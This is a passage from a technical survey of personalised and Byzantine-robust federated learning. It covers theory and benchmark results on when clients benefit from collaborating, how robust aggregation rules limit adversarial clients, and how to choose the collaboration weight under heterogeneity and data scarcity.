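Intermediate methods therefore can't improve on the worst-case rate. They can still perform better in practice, through better constants or by exploiting how the clients resemble each other.

### When a client has enough data of its own

Domain adaptation, an older field, studies the same decision for a single learner that has a few examples from its target population and many from a related one. For a client, the related examples are the other clients' data. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) considered a learner that minimises a weighted combination of its training errors on the two sets, and asked which weight gives the best guarantee.

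Their bound depends on the complexity of the model family, *d* (the VC dimension, which equals the pseudo-dimension when the loss counts errors), and on a divergence *A* between the two populations. *A* includes how well a classifier can tell the two populations apart and how badly the best single model for both would do. If the others hold unlimited data and the client puts weight *w* on its own, the part of the bound that depends on *w* is proportional to

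$$w\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + (1-w)A.$$

This is a straight line in *w*, so the best choice is always one of the ends, as in the theorem of the alternative. Once *m* reaches *d*/*A*², the client should use only its own data, however much the others have. Mean estimation favours a mixture because its two errors are squared, so a little of each adds up to less than a lot of one. Below the threshold, this bound also favours a mixture if the others' data is limited. For example, if the threshold is 3,130 examples, the client has 1,000 and the others have 10,000 between them, the client should put about 27% of the weight on its own data, three times as much as if every example counted equally.

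That threshold comes from a test in which a model classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The model used the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs, so *d* was 1,601, and the researchers set *A* to 0.715 to resemble their data. Clothing reviews served as the client's own data, and reviews of other products as everyone else's. As the bound predicts, the best weight on the clothing reviews rose as their number grew. But 3,130 is only a rough guide, because the calculation leaves out constants and a logarithm from the full bound. Including them would raise the threshold to at least a few hundred thousand reviews.

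All of these conditions compare a client's sample size with the difficulty of its task divided by the squared difference between clients.

| Analysis | Measure of difference | Condition for using others' data |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue and Kleinberg, mean estimation | τ², the variance of the true means | A shared estimate beats local training if *m* < σ²/τ² |
| Chen, Zheng and colleagues, strongly convex losses | *R*², the spread of the best models | A shared model beats local training if *m* is below about 1/*R*² |
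| Ben-David and colleagues, classification | *A*, the divergence between populations | Some weight on others' data improves the bound if *m* < *d*/*A*² |

Halving the distance between clients therefore quadruples the amount of data a client can hold before it should stop collaborating.

### How the methods compare in benchmarks

Some recent experiments show the predicted switch. *Heterogeneity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning for Industrial Predictive Analytics* (2026) reports simulations at two levels of heterogeneity. Local training did worst at the lower level but overtook the shared model at the higher one, where its median prediction error was 4.38%. Personalised models had the lowest error at both levels (3.71% at the higher one). *APFL* (2025) compares methods on two image collections. The strongest competitor was a method that trains one shared model, until the Dirichlet parameter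 α fell to 0.1 and two personalised methods overtook it. Increasing the number of clients from 50 to 100 left each with less data and generally lowered the accuracy of every method.

Brännvall (2026), in *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics*, varied the sample size over a wider range, cutting the number of images per client from 4,000 to 200 by spreading the same images over more clients. One group of clients held only photographs of vehicles from CIFAR-10, and the other only animals. Ditto, one of the methods in the table, gives each client a personal model and keeps it near a shared one. Accuracy is measured on test images of the kind each client holds.

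| Images per client | 4,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 76.7% | 71.3% | 60.6% | 52.6% | 44.6% |
| Federated averaging | 70.9% | 57.7% | 42.1% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Ditto | 82.5% | 78.0% | 69.5% | 57.5% | 49.6% |
| One model per group, trained on pooled images | 87.1% | 87.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% | 86.3% |

Ditto beat both local training and the shared model at every dataset size, with a lead of five to nine points over local training. The shared model never beat local training, although it was only about one point behind at 200 images. These are single runs, but Brännvall reports that results varied by less than 0.5% between random seeds.

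Federated averaging declines in this table even though the total number of images hardly changed. In the theory, its error depends on the total *nm* and on the spread *R*², so it should have stayed about the same. But Chen, Zheng and colleagues assume that training finds the exact minimum of the average loss. In practice, each client trains for a while on its own few images, the resulting models drift apart, and their average can be poor. Brännvall's test with more groups is consistent with this explanation. As the number of groups rose from three to ten, the accuracy of federated averaging fell from 55% to 17%, while that of local training rose from 78% to 100%, because with ten groups each client saw only one class. A single model that recognised all ten classes would have served every client fairly well, but federated averaging did not find one.

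Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging*, found that on brain scans, a federation of one large site and several small ones did better than a federation of equal-sized sites, especially when data were scarce. Donahue and Kleinberg's formula predicts no difference if the sites' populations are alike, because it then depends only on the total number of examples. The large site may help because it sends back a better-trained model in every round.

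Personalised methods don't always beat local training. *Whom to Trust?* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2025) compared many of them with local training and with a model trained on the pooled data. The first two rows of the table use 15 clients. In the last two, clients differ in both their classes and the style of their images, such as sketches or photographs.

| Setting | Pooled data | Local training | Federated averaging | Ditto |
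|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 87.9% | 88.0% | 64.4% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet split | 87.9% | 83.9% | 70.3% | 83.9% |
| DomainNet, 30 clients with two classes each | 66.2% | 84.6% | 31.0% | 81.5% |
| Office-10, 20 clients with two classes each | 40.9% | 86.8% | 37.3% | 80.6% |

In the first row, even pooling all the data would not have helped, so no method could gain much. Fifteen clients sharing CIFAR-10's training images would also have about 3,000 each, which is plenty for telling two classes apart. Abourayya and colleagues question whether such tests are well posed, since a method can look good just by staying close to local training. On the Dirichlet split, a gain of four points was possible, but Ditto achieved none of it. Abourayya and colleagues' own method, in which clients exchange predictions on a shared set of unlabelled images, reached 86.2%.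 Some of that gain may come from the 3,000 extra images, which local training didn't use.

Ditto did better when the clients differed only in style and each held all the classes. In a test on Office-10, each of the dataset's four image sources was one client. Training alone, the clients scored 39%, 71%, 76% and 81%. Ditto changed these scores by +19, +4, +2 and −3 points, so the clients that did worst alone gained the most.

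Averaging accuracy over clients hides this pattern, so *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) also reports results for the client with the lowest accuracy. On skin images from several medical institutions, its method raised that client's accuracy by 13 points over local training.

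## What do adversarial clients cost when everyone trains one shared model?

The comparisons so far covered only clients that send updates computed from their own data. An adversarial client can send anything, and under full collaboration (λ = 1) the other clients have no model of their own to use instead. Robust aggregation limits the damage, but it also discards some information from honest clients. Both the damage and the lost information increase when honest clients have dissimilar data or little of it.

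### Why a plain average fails

Suppose four honest clients and one adversary each send an update for a single parameter. The honest updates are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which average 3. If the server averages all five updates, the adversary can make the average equal any value *z* by sending 5*z* − 12. For example, it can send −62 to make the average −10. Adding honest clients doesn't prevent this, because the adversary can send an update of larger magnitude.

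An adversary can also do harm with updates of ordinary size. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits at random among 40 machines and poisoned the labels on two of them by the digit-reversing rule described earlier. When the server averaged the updates, the poisoning reduced a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. When the server instead took the median of each parameter's updates, accuracy was 87.2%.

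### Trimming and mixing, step by step

The trimmed mean drops the *f* largest and *f* smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Suppose *f* = 1 and the adversary in the five-client example sends −100. The server drops −100 and 6 and averages 1, 2 and 3, which gives 2. This is below the honest average of 3 because the server also dropped an honest value, 6.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, an extra step before the aggregation rule. The server replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates nearest to it, counting the update itself. In the example, the four updates nearest to 1 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which average 3, and the other honest clients also get 3. The adversary's four nearest are −100, 1, 2 and 3, which average −23.5. The trimmed mean of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −23.5 is 3, the same as the honest average.

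A less extreme false update is harder to remove. If the adversary sends −1, its update is closer to 1 and 2 than the honest 6 is. After mixing, three clients have 1.25 and two have 3, and the trimmed mean is 1.83.

| Server's method | Result if the adversary sends −100 | Result if it sends −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −17.6 | 2.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 2 |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | 3 | 1.83 |

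Against the small lie, the plain average comes closest to 3.

Mixing helps most with rules that ignore much of what clients send. Suppose eleven clients are all honest, and six send 1 while five send −1. The average is 0.09, but the median is 1. If the server allows for two adversaries, it first replaces each update with the average of the nine closest updates, including itself. The six clients now have 0.33 and the five have −0.11, so the median falls to 0.33. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses a similar example to show that robust rules can fail without any adversary.

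### Comparing rules by their robustness coefficient

The robustness coefficient κ measures the worst error of an aggregation rule. A rule *F* is (*f*, κ)-robust if, for any *n* updates and every group *S* of *n* − *f* of them,

$$\big\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\big\|^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the group's average. The group *S* stands for the honest clients. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group that might be. In the example, the honest updates have a variance of 3.5 and the trimmed mean has a squared error of 1, a ratio of 0.29.

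No rule can have a κ below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). For example, suppose that one of five clients is an adversary, and that four clients send 0 and one sends 1. If the adversary sent 1, the honest updates are all 0 and their variance is 0, so the rule must return 0. If the adversary sent 0, the rule receives the same five updates and still returns 0, but the honest updates are now 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance, so κ must be at least 1/3, which is *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) for *n* = 5 and *f* = 1.

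The table gives κ for 20 clients, using formulas from *Fixing by Mixing* that leave out constant factors.

| Rule | What the server uses | *f* = 2 | *f* = 4 | *f* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | The average of each parameter's middle values | 0.14 | 0.44 | 25 |
| Krum | The one update closest to its neighbours | 1.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| Median | The middle value of each parameter | 1.3 | 1.8 | 30 |
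| Geometric median | The point with the smallest total distance to all updates | 1.3 | 1.8 | 30 |
| Lower limit for any rule | | 0.13 | 0.33 | 4.5 |

For the last three rules, κ stays near 1 even when adversaries are rare. Mixing reduces it to the order of *f*/*n*, since the new coefficient is at most 8*f*/(*n* − *f*) times (κ + 1). If κ starts at 1, this bound is 0.16 with one adversary among 100 clients. With two among 20, it is 1.8, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

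Mixing also helped with larger fractions of adversarial clients. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them adversarial, and a Dirichlet parameter α of 0.1. They recorded each aggregation rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without mixing, this was 10% for Krum, 19% for the median, 27% for the trimmed mean and 58% for the geometric median. With mixing, it was between 70% and 79% for all four. Plain averaging without adversaries reached 98%, 19 points higher than the best defence.

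### Honest diversity sets the limit

Suppose ten hospitals want to estimate the average time that patients spend on a ventilator. Nine report 5 days and one reports 14, and at most one hospital is adversarial. If the hospital that reported 14 is adversarial, the average across the honest hospitals is 5. If that hospital is honest and one of the other nine is adversarial, the average is 6. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it can't be right in both. An answer of 5.5 is wrong by half a day either way, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error. More patients per hospital wouldn't help, because the server still wouldn't know which hospital to believe.

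Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. For any training algorithm, there are honest clients with gradient dissimilarity *G* for which the final model misses the best shared one. At that final model, the squared gradient of the average honest loss is still at least of the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2,$$

although it would be zero at the best shared model. The bound holds however long training lasts. Robust gradient descent nearly reaches it, because its squared gradient falls to at most 4κ*G*² after many rounds, and good rules have a κ of the order of *f*/*n*.

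In mean estimation, when clients have plenty of data, a few adversaries add less error than the differences among honest clients do, provided the server uses a good aggregation rule. The squared error of a shared estimate, averaged over honest clients, is Δ² without adversaries and at most (1 + κ)Δ² with them. With two adversaries among 20 clients, the best possible κ adds at most 12.5% to the error. With nine, the error could be 5.5 times as large as without adversaries.

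Many rules do worse than the best one. Karimireddy and colleagues tested several on handwritten digits, first with 20 honest clients whose data differed, and then with 25 clients, five of which mounted a mimic attack by copying one honest client. They also tested bucketing, a remedy in which the server randomly pairs the updates and averages each pair before applying the rule. The averaged pairs differ less than single updates, but one adversary now corrupts a whole pair.

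| Rule | No adversaries | 20% mimic | 20% mimic, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping, which shortens any update that lies far from a reference point, was the only robust rule that did about as well as the plain average throughout. In the first column, three rules lost 9 to 18 points with no adversary present. The same rules scored 97.7% or more when the clients' data were alike.

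The lower bound has an exception when a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, because all the honest gradients then vanish at that model and *G* = 0. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training converges to the best model in this case, provided *B* is small enough. Honest updates become more alike during training, so false ones become easier to spot. With 10% adversaries, their proof requires *B* below about 0.4, even if the constant in the aggregation rule's own guarantee is 1. A large network might come close to a perfect fit on images with skewed labels. The exception can't apply to the tenth hospital in the earlier example, where the same readings call for opposite predictions.

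### When fewer than half is already too many

Theory usually assumes only that adversaries are a minority. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that this isn't enough under (*G*, *B*)-dissimilarity. Any algorithm can fail completely unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

*G* reflects how far apart the honest clients' best models are, and *B* reflects how unequal their gradients are in size. Suppose only one of ten honest hospitals treats patients with a certain drug, so only its loss depends on the drug's coefficient. If that hospital's gradient is *g*, the average over all ten is *g*/10, whose square is 0.01*g*². The mean squared distance from that average is 0.09*g*², nine times as much, so *B*² = 9 and the limit is 1/11.

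One adversary among eleven clients is enough to reach that limit. It can claim to have records showing the opposite effect for the same drug, and no other client has data that could show which records are right. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of hospitals, assuming that all hospitals with relevant data have equally steep losses.

| Honest hospitals with relevant data, out of ten | *B* | Limit on *f*/*n* | Adversaries the ten can withstand |
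|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/11 | 0 |

In each row, the adversaries must be fewer than the honest clients that know something about the parameter.

Experiments also show that training can fail when adversaries make up well under half of the clients. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine adversaries flipped the signs of their updates. Four robust rules, all with mixing, failed to converge once adversaries made up more than a quarter of the clients. The formula gives a limit of one quarter if *B*² = 2. Since the test used only one attack, the true limit for this task may be lower.

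Below the limit, *B* still makes the error larger. With an (*f*, κ)-robust rule, the squared gradient settles at no more than

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

provided κ*B*² < 1. With two adversaries among 20 clients, κ is at best 0.125. At *B* = 1, the bound is 14% higher than at *B* = 0, and at *B* = 2 it is twice as high. At *B* = 3, the condition fails and there is no guarantee. Training may also slow down as κ*B*² approaches 1.

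### Few samples give adversaries more room

Chance differences between small samples also give adversaries cover, even if all honest clients draw from the same distribution. Yin and colleagues studied this case with *n* clients that each hold *m* examples. For strongly convex losses, they proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error in the parameters below the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left(\frac{f}{n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

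A client that trains alone has an error of about 1/√*m*, so the bracket is the fraction of that error left after collaboration. Its first term comes from the adversaries, and adding clients doesn't reduce it if *f*/*n* stays the same. Gradient descent with the trimmed mean reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if extreme gradients are rare.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that the gradients' covariance is bounded, which allows more extreme gradients. Honest clients then produce more outliers, which makes adversaries harder to detect. For a single parameter, the bracketed term becomes $\sqrt{f/n+1/n}$. The table shows the fraction of the local-training error that remains under each formula, with constants set to 1.

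| Adversarial fraction | 100 clients, Yin | 10,000 clients, Yin | 100 clients, Zhu | 10,000 clients, Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Without adversaries, increasing the number of clients a hundredfold cuts the error to a tenth. When 10% of clients are adversarial, the same increase cuts the error by less than half under Yin's formula and hardly at all under Zhu's. In both formulas, the error that adversaries add doubles when each client has a quarter as much data.

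The choice of rule also matters when data are scarce. The guarantee for the median has an extra term of order 1/*m*, which is the larger part of the sampling error when each client has fewer examples than there are clients. With 20 examples at each of 100 clients, it is 0.05, compared with 0.022 for the 1/√(*nm*) term. For both the median and the trimmed mean, Zhu and colleagues found that the adversaries' term grows with √*d*, where *d* is the number of parameters, so it is 100 times larger with 10,000 parameters than with one. Other rules avoid this factor by looking for directions in which the updates vary too much, but they need far more computation, and Zhu and colleagues had to apply them to blocks of 1,000 parameters at a time.

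When clients have little data, sampling noise adds to the real differences between them. In the mean-estimation setting described earlier, this noise makes up nearly three quarters of the variance between the clients' averages. A robust rule's error can be as large as κ times the variance of its inputs, so scarcity makes the possible error there almost four times as large as real differences alone would.

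### Can more samples make up for a large *B*?

The condition κ*B*² < 1 takes *B* as given. Toso, Anderson and colleagues instead derived *G* and *B* for regression in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026). In their setup, each honest client's outputs follow its own true model plus noise, and each client computes a gradient from τ new examples in every round.

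For linear regression, the difference between a client's gradient and the honest average has three parts. The first comes from differences between clients' true models and doesn't depend on τ. The second comes from noise in the outputs, and its square shrinks as 1/τ. These two parts make up *G*². The third comes from chance differences in the clients' inputs, which make some clients' losses steeper than others' in a given round. This part grows with the distance between the current model and the clients' true models, so it gives *B*², which also shrinks as 1/τ.

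The condition κ*B*² < 1 therefore holds once τ, the number of new examples each client uses per round, is large enough. Suppose *B*² is 4 (an invented figure) with ten examples per round, and nine of 20 clients are adversarial. The best possible κ is then 4.5, so κ*B*² is 18. Since *B*² is proportional to 1/τ, κ*B*² falls below 1 when τ exceeds 180. Adversarial clients must still make up less than half of the total (*f* < *n*/2).

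The final error contains a noise term that shrinks as 1/τ and a term equal to κ times the squared differences between the clients' true models. More samples don't remove the second term.

The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that all clients' inputs have the same covariance, after rescaling if necessary. Every client's loss is then equally steep, apart from chance differences. This assumption excludes cases like the drug that only one hospital uses, where *B* stays at 3 however many patients the hospitals have.

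The second assumption is that each client gets new examples every round. At 180 examples per round, each client needs 180,000 for 1,000 rounds. A client with 128 examples has to reuse them, so the same chance differences recur in every round. The result therefore doesn't cover small fixed datasets, which are the main reason clients collaborate, and Toso and colleagues leave these to future work. For nonlinear models, their result also requires τ to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which would be impractical for a large network.

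### A newer rule under strong heterogeneity

Most robust rules favour updates that lie close together, which helps adversaries that cooperate. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) also penalises updates that are too similar. It gives each client two scores. The first is high if the client's update lies close to the others, leaving out the *f* − 1 nearest and the *f* farthest. The second is low if the updates from the client and its *f* − 1 nearest neighbours are nearly identical. The server multiplies the two scores, drops the *f* clients with the lowest products and averages the remaining updates, weighted by their products.

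The test of the rule used CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, and three of the ten clients were adversaries. Each client took ten training steps per round. The table gives the shared model's final accuracy.

| Rule | No attack | ALIE | Fall of Empires, enlarged | Label flipping | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.3% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 58.8% | 10.0% |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | 77.0% | 10.3% | 69.4% | 58.0% | 69.3% |
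| Mixing, then centred clipping | 76.6% | 23.7% | 47.9% | 61.8% | 65.9% |
| PRODIGY | 74.7% | 66.1% | 68.1% | 62.7% | 61.5% |

PRODIGY's lowest score, 61.5%, was far above the other rules' lowest scores. Under ALIE with 20 clients, raising the share of adversaries from 10% to 30% reduced PRODIGY's accuracy from 70% to 62%, and that of the trimmed mean with mixing from 53% to 16%. On FEMNIST, where clients differ in handwriting, PRODIGY scored at least 68% under every attack with 30% adversaries, and 88% without an attack.

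Its lead under ALIE probably depends on how the adversaries behaved, because in the ALIE and Fall of Empires tests they all sent the same update, a pattern the second score penalises. Adversaries that know the rule could vary their updates slightly, and Ergisi and colleagues leave the best such attack to future work. They have no theoretical guarantee for the rule, and it works best when the server has an accurate estimate of *f*.

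PRODIGY also did poorly against sign flipping, scoring 37% with 20 clients and 30% adversaries, compared with 44% for the trimmed mean with mixing. Honest updates differed so much that a reversed update could be closer to an honest update than another honest update was. When clients sent running averages of their recent gradients (momentum), plain averaging withstood sign flipping best. In the ten-client test, it scored 64%, compared with 47% for PRODIGY.

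### When the plain average does better

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, explain why a plain average can beat robust rules. They consider adversaries whose labels are false but who otherwise follow the procedure, and so can't send arbitrarily large updates. If each adversary's gradient lies within a distance *A* of the honest average, *f* such clients out of *n* can shift the plain average by at most (*f*/*n*)*A*.

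A robust rule can be wrong by up to √κ·*G*, because it may discard honest clients that differ from the rest. With two adversaries among 20 clients, the worst-case error is 0.1*A* for the plain average and 0.35*G* for the best possible robust rule. The plain average therefore has the smaller worst-case error unless poisoned updates lie more than 3.5 times as far from the honest average as honest ones typically do. This is also why the plain average came closest in the five-client example when the adversary sent −1.

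Peng and colleagues prove that, when data are sufficiently heterogeneous, the plain average has a lower error bound than leading robust rules, and no method can improve on the average by more than a constant factor. This is consistent with the lower bound of order (*f*/*n*)*G*², which applies to adversaries that can send anything.

How well the median protects accuracy depends on how much clients' data differ. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the machines had similar data, and wrong labels on 5% of them lowered accuracy by 11 points with plain averaging but by less than one point with the median. The median lost little because the honest machines differed little, so it discarded little useful information.

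Results for label flipping on heterogeneous data are mixed. Peng and colleagues' experiments, with 10% of clients poisoned, support their theory. Ergisi and colleagues poisoned 30% of clients. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, the plain average scored 59% and the trimmed mean with mixing scored 58% without momentum. With momentum, they scored 55% and 63% respectively. On FEMNIST without momentum, the plain average scored 68% and the trimmed mean 83%. The advantage of plain averaging may therefore disappear at higher adversarial fractions, or it may require more heterogeneity than these datasets have.

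Plain averaging is also safe only if the server can rule out arbitrary updates. Even in a hospital federation where deliberate attacks are unlikely, a software fault could cause one hospital to send an update a thousand times too large, and a plain average would pass the error on to every member's model.

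## How far should a client rely on the others when all three factors act at once?

Allouah and colleagues analysed heterogeneity, scarcity and adversaries together and derived the collaboration level λ that gives a client the best guarantee. Their result for λ is a formula in mean estimation and an approximate rule in binary classification. Both come from upper bounds on the error, so they are more reliable for predicting how λ should change with each factor than for setting its exact value.

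### The objective and the algorithm

Client *i* minimises the mixed loss introduced earlier, with weight 1 − λ on its own loss and λ on the honest clients' average loss. The client doesn't know which clients are honest, so it can't compute this average and instead estimates the gradient with robust aggregation. An earlier paper, *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020), calls this mixing data interpolation, but it assumes that all clients are honest and uses λ for the weight on the client's own data.

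Before training, the client chooses a starting model, λ, an aggregation rule, a step size η and a number of rounds. Each round has five steps:

1. The client sends its current model to all other clients.
2. Each honest client computes the gradient of its own loss at that model and sends it back. Adversarial clients send back anything they like.
3. The client computes the gradient $g_i$ of its own loss at the same model.
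4. It applies the robust aggregation rule to all *n* gradients, including its own, and gets a combined gradient *R*.
5. It takes a step against a mixture of the two:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \Pi_\Theta\big(\theta_i - \eta\,[(1-\lambda)\,g_i + \lambda R]\big).$$

The symbol $\Pi_\Theta$ means that if the step leaves the allowed set of models, the client moves to the nearest model inside it.

In the earlier example, four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 6 and an adversary sends −100. The trimmed mean is 2, while the honest average is 3. At λ = 0.5, the client whose own gradient is 6 would use 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Without the adversary, it would have used 4.5. The trimmed mean is off by 1, but the client's step is off by only 0.5, because λ scales any error the adversary causes.

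### The error in estimating a mean

In mean estimation the algorithm reduces to one formula. Each client computes the average $\hat y_i$ of its own *m* values, and client *i* combines it with a robust aggregate *F* of everyone's averages:

$$y_i^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat y_i + \lambda F(\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n).$$

This estimate can miss the client's true mean $\mu_i$ for three reasons. The samples are finite, the honest clients' common mean $\bar\mu_{\mathcal{C}}$ differs from $\mu_i$, and adversaries distort the aggregate. Allouah and colleagues bound each part separately. With *c* = 1 − 1/(*n* − *f*), which is almost 1 in a large federation, their bound is

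$$\mathbb{E}\|y_i^\lambda-\mu_i\|^2 \le 3\Big[(1-2c\lambda+c\lambda^2)\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \lambda^2\|\mu_i-\bar\mu_{\mathcal{C}}\|^2 + \lambda^2\kappa\Big(c\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\Delta^2\Big)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is sampling noise, which falls from σ²/*m* at λ = 0 to σ²/((*n* − *f*)*m*) at λ = 1. The second is the bias from relying on clients with a different mean, and the third is the adversaries' contribution. The third term follows from the robustness coefficient κ, which limits the aggregate's squared error to κ times the variance of the honest inputs. Those inputs are sample averages, so their variance includes noise (σ²/*m*) and real differences (Δ²). The factor 3 comes from an inequality for the square of a sum of three parts. It multiplies every term, so it doesn't affect the best λ.

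The table gives the parts of the bound for a typical client in the default setting, with 20 values per client, σ = 15 and true means with a standard deviation σ_h of 2. Of the 600 clients, 100 are adversarial. The figures omit the factor 3 and use the lowest possible κ, *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) = 0.25.

| λ | Sampling noise | Bias | Adversaries hiding in noise | Adversaries hiding in real differences | Total |
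|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.25 |
| 0.59 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 7.8 |

### The best λ for a mean

The bound is quadratic in λ, so its lowest point is where the derivative is zero. Half the derivative of the expression in brackets is

$$-c\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \lambda\Big[(1+\kappa)\,c\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \|\mu_i-\bar\mu_{\mathcal{C}}\|^2+\kappa\Delta^2\Big],$$

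and setting it to zero gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{c\,\sigma^2/m}{(1+\kappa)\,c\,\sigma^2/m+\|\mu_i-\bar\mu_{\mathcal{C}}\|^2+\kappa\Delta^2}.$$

Clients in the same federation should therefore choose different levels of collaboration. In the default setting, a client whose true mean equals the honest average gets λ = 0.75, and one whose mean is two standard deviations from that average gets 0.36.

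For a typical client, Allouah and colleagues replace both squared distances by $c\,\sigma_h^2$, the average squared distance between a client's true mean and the honest average. The formula then splits into two factors:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{1+\kappa}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+m\,\sigma_h^2}.$$

The first factor is an upper limit that depends only on the adversaries. The second is the weight that Donahue and Kleinberg derived for honest clients. The next table varies the number of adversaries and the sample size, with 600 clients, σ = 15 and σ_h = 2 held fixed.

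| Adversaries | κ | Ceiling 1/(1 + κ) | λ* with 5 values | λ* with 20 values | λ* with 200 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 250 | 2.50 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

With κ = *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), the ceiling equals (*n* − 2*f*)/(*n* − *f*), the share of honest clients that would remain if each adversary cancelled out one of them. Even a client with almost no data, in a federation where all honest clients are alike, shouldn't exceed this ceiling, because its own values are the only ones it knows to be genuine.

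Scarcity appears twice in the formula, as σ²/*m* in the numerator, which is the client's reason to collaborate, and as κσ²/*m* in the denominator, which is the extra noise in the honest averages that helps adversaries hide. If adversaries could exploit only real differences between clients, the best λ with 100 adversaries would be 0.90 with five values and 0.69 with 20, instead of 0.73 and 0.59. With 200 values, the best λ is nearly the same either way.

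### What choosing λ well achieves

Write *s* for σ²/*m*, the error of a client that trains alone, and *h* for σ_h². If the client uses the best λ, the expression in brackets becomes, for a large federation,

$$\frac{s\,h}{s+h} + \frac{f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{s^2}{s+h}.$$

The first part is the lowest error possible without adversaries, and the second is the error that adversaries add. In the default setting these are 2.95 and 1.66. The second part is at most *f*/(*n* − *f*) times the local error, however much the clients differ. At λ = 1, the adversaries' part is κ(*s* + *h*), which grows without limit as the clients become more different. Choosing λ well prevents this unlimited growth, because a client already relies less on dissimilar partners.

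Another analysis supports the link between adversaries and sampling noise. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, studied a method that gives each data source its own estimate and allows a fraction of the sources to hold corrupted data. For values that follow a bell curve with variance 1, each honest client's error (not squared) is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \min\Big\{\delta, \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big\} + \frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m},$$

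leaving out logarithms. Here δ measures how far the honest clients' true means lie from a common centre. The adversaries' term is a fraction of the local error 1/√*m* and doesn't contain δ. Squared, it is (*f*/*n*)² times the local squared error. This is smaller than the *f*/(*n* − *f*) above, because Duan and Wang assume a bell curve, while the definition of κ has to cover any set of honest inputs.

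A client also loses little by getting λ slightly wrong, because the bound is flat near its minimum. A client that allows for 150 adversaries when there are none uses λ = 0.49 instead of 0.74, and its error is 3.9 instead of 3.0 if the robust rule returns the honest average. A client that uses 0.74 when there are 150 adversaries has a bound of 7.1 instead of 5.7, again without the factor 3. Both are well below the 11.25 of local training. But with 150 adversaries, λ = 1 is just over twice the best value, and beyond that point the guarantee is worse than that of local training.

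### Building the bound for classification

For binary classification, Allouah and colleagues assume a loss between 0 and 1 and a bounded set of allowed models. They also assume that every honest client's empirical loss has curvature between two positive numbers, μ and *L*, which makes it strongly convex and smooth. They then bound the client's excess risk over its best possible model, and this bound has three main parts.

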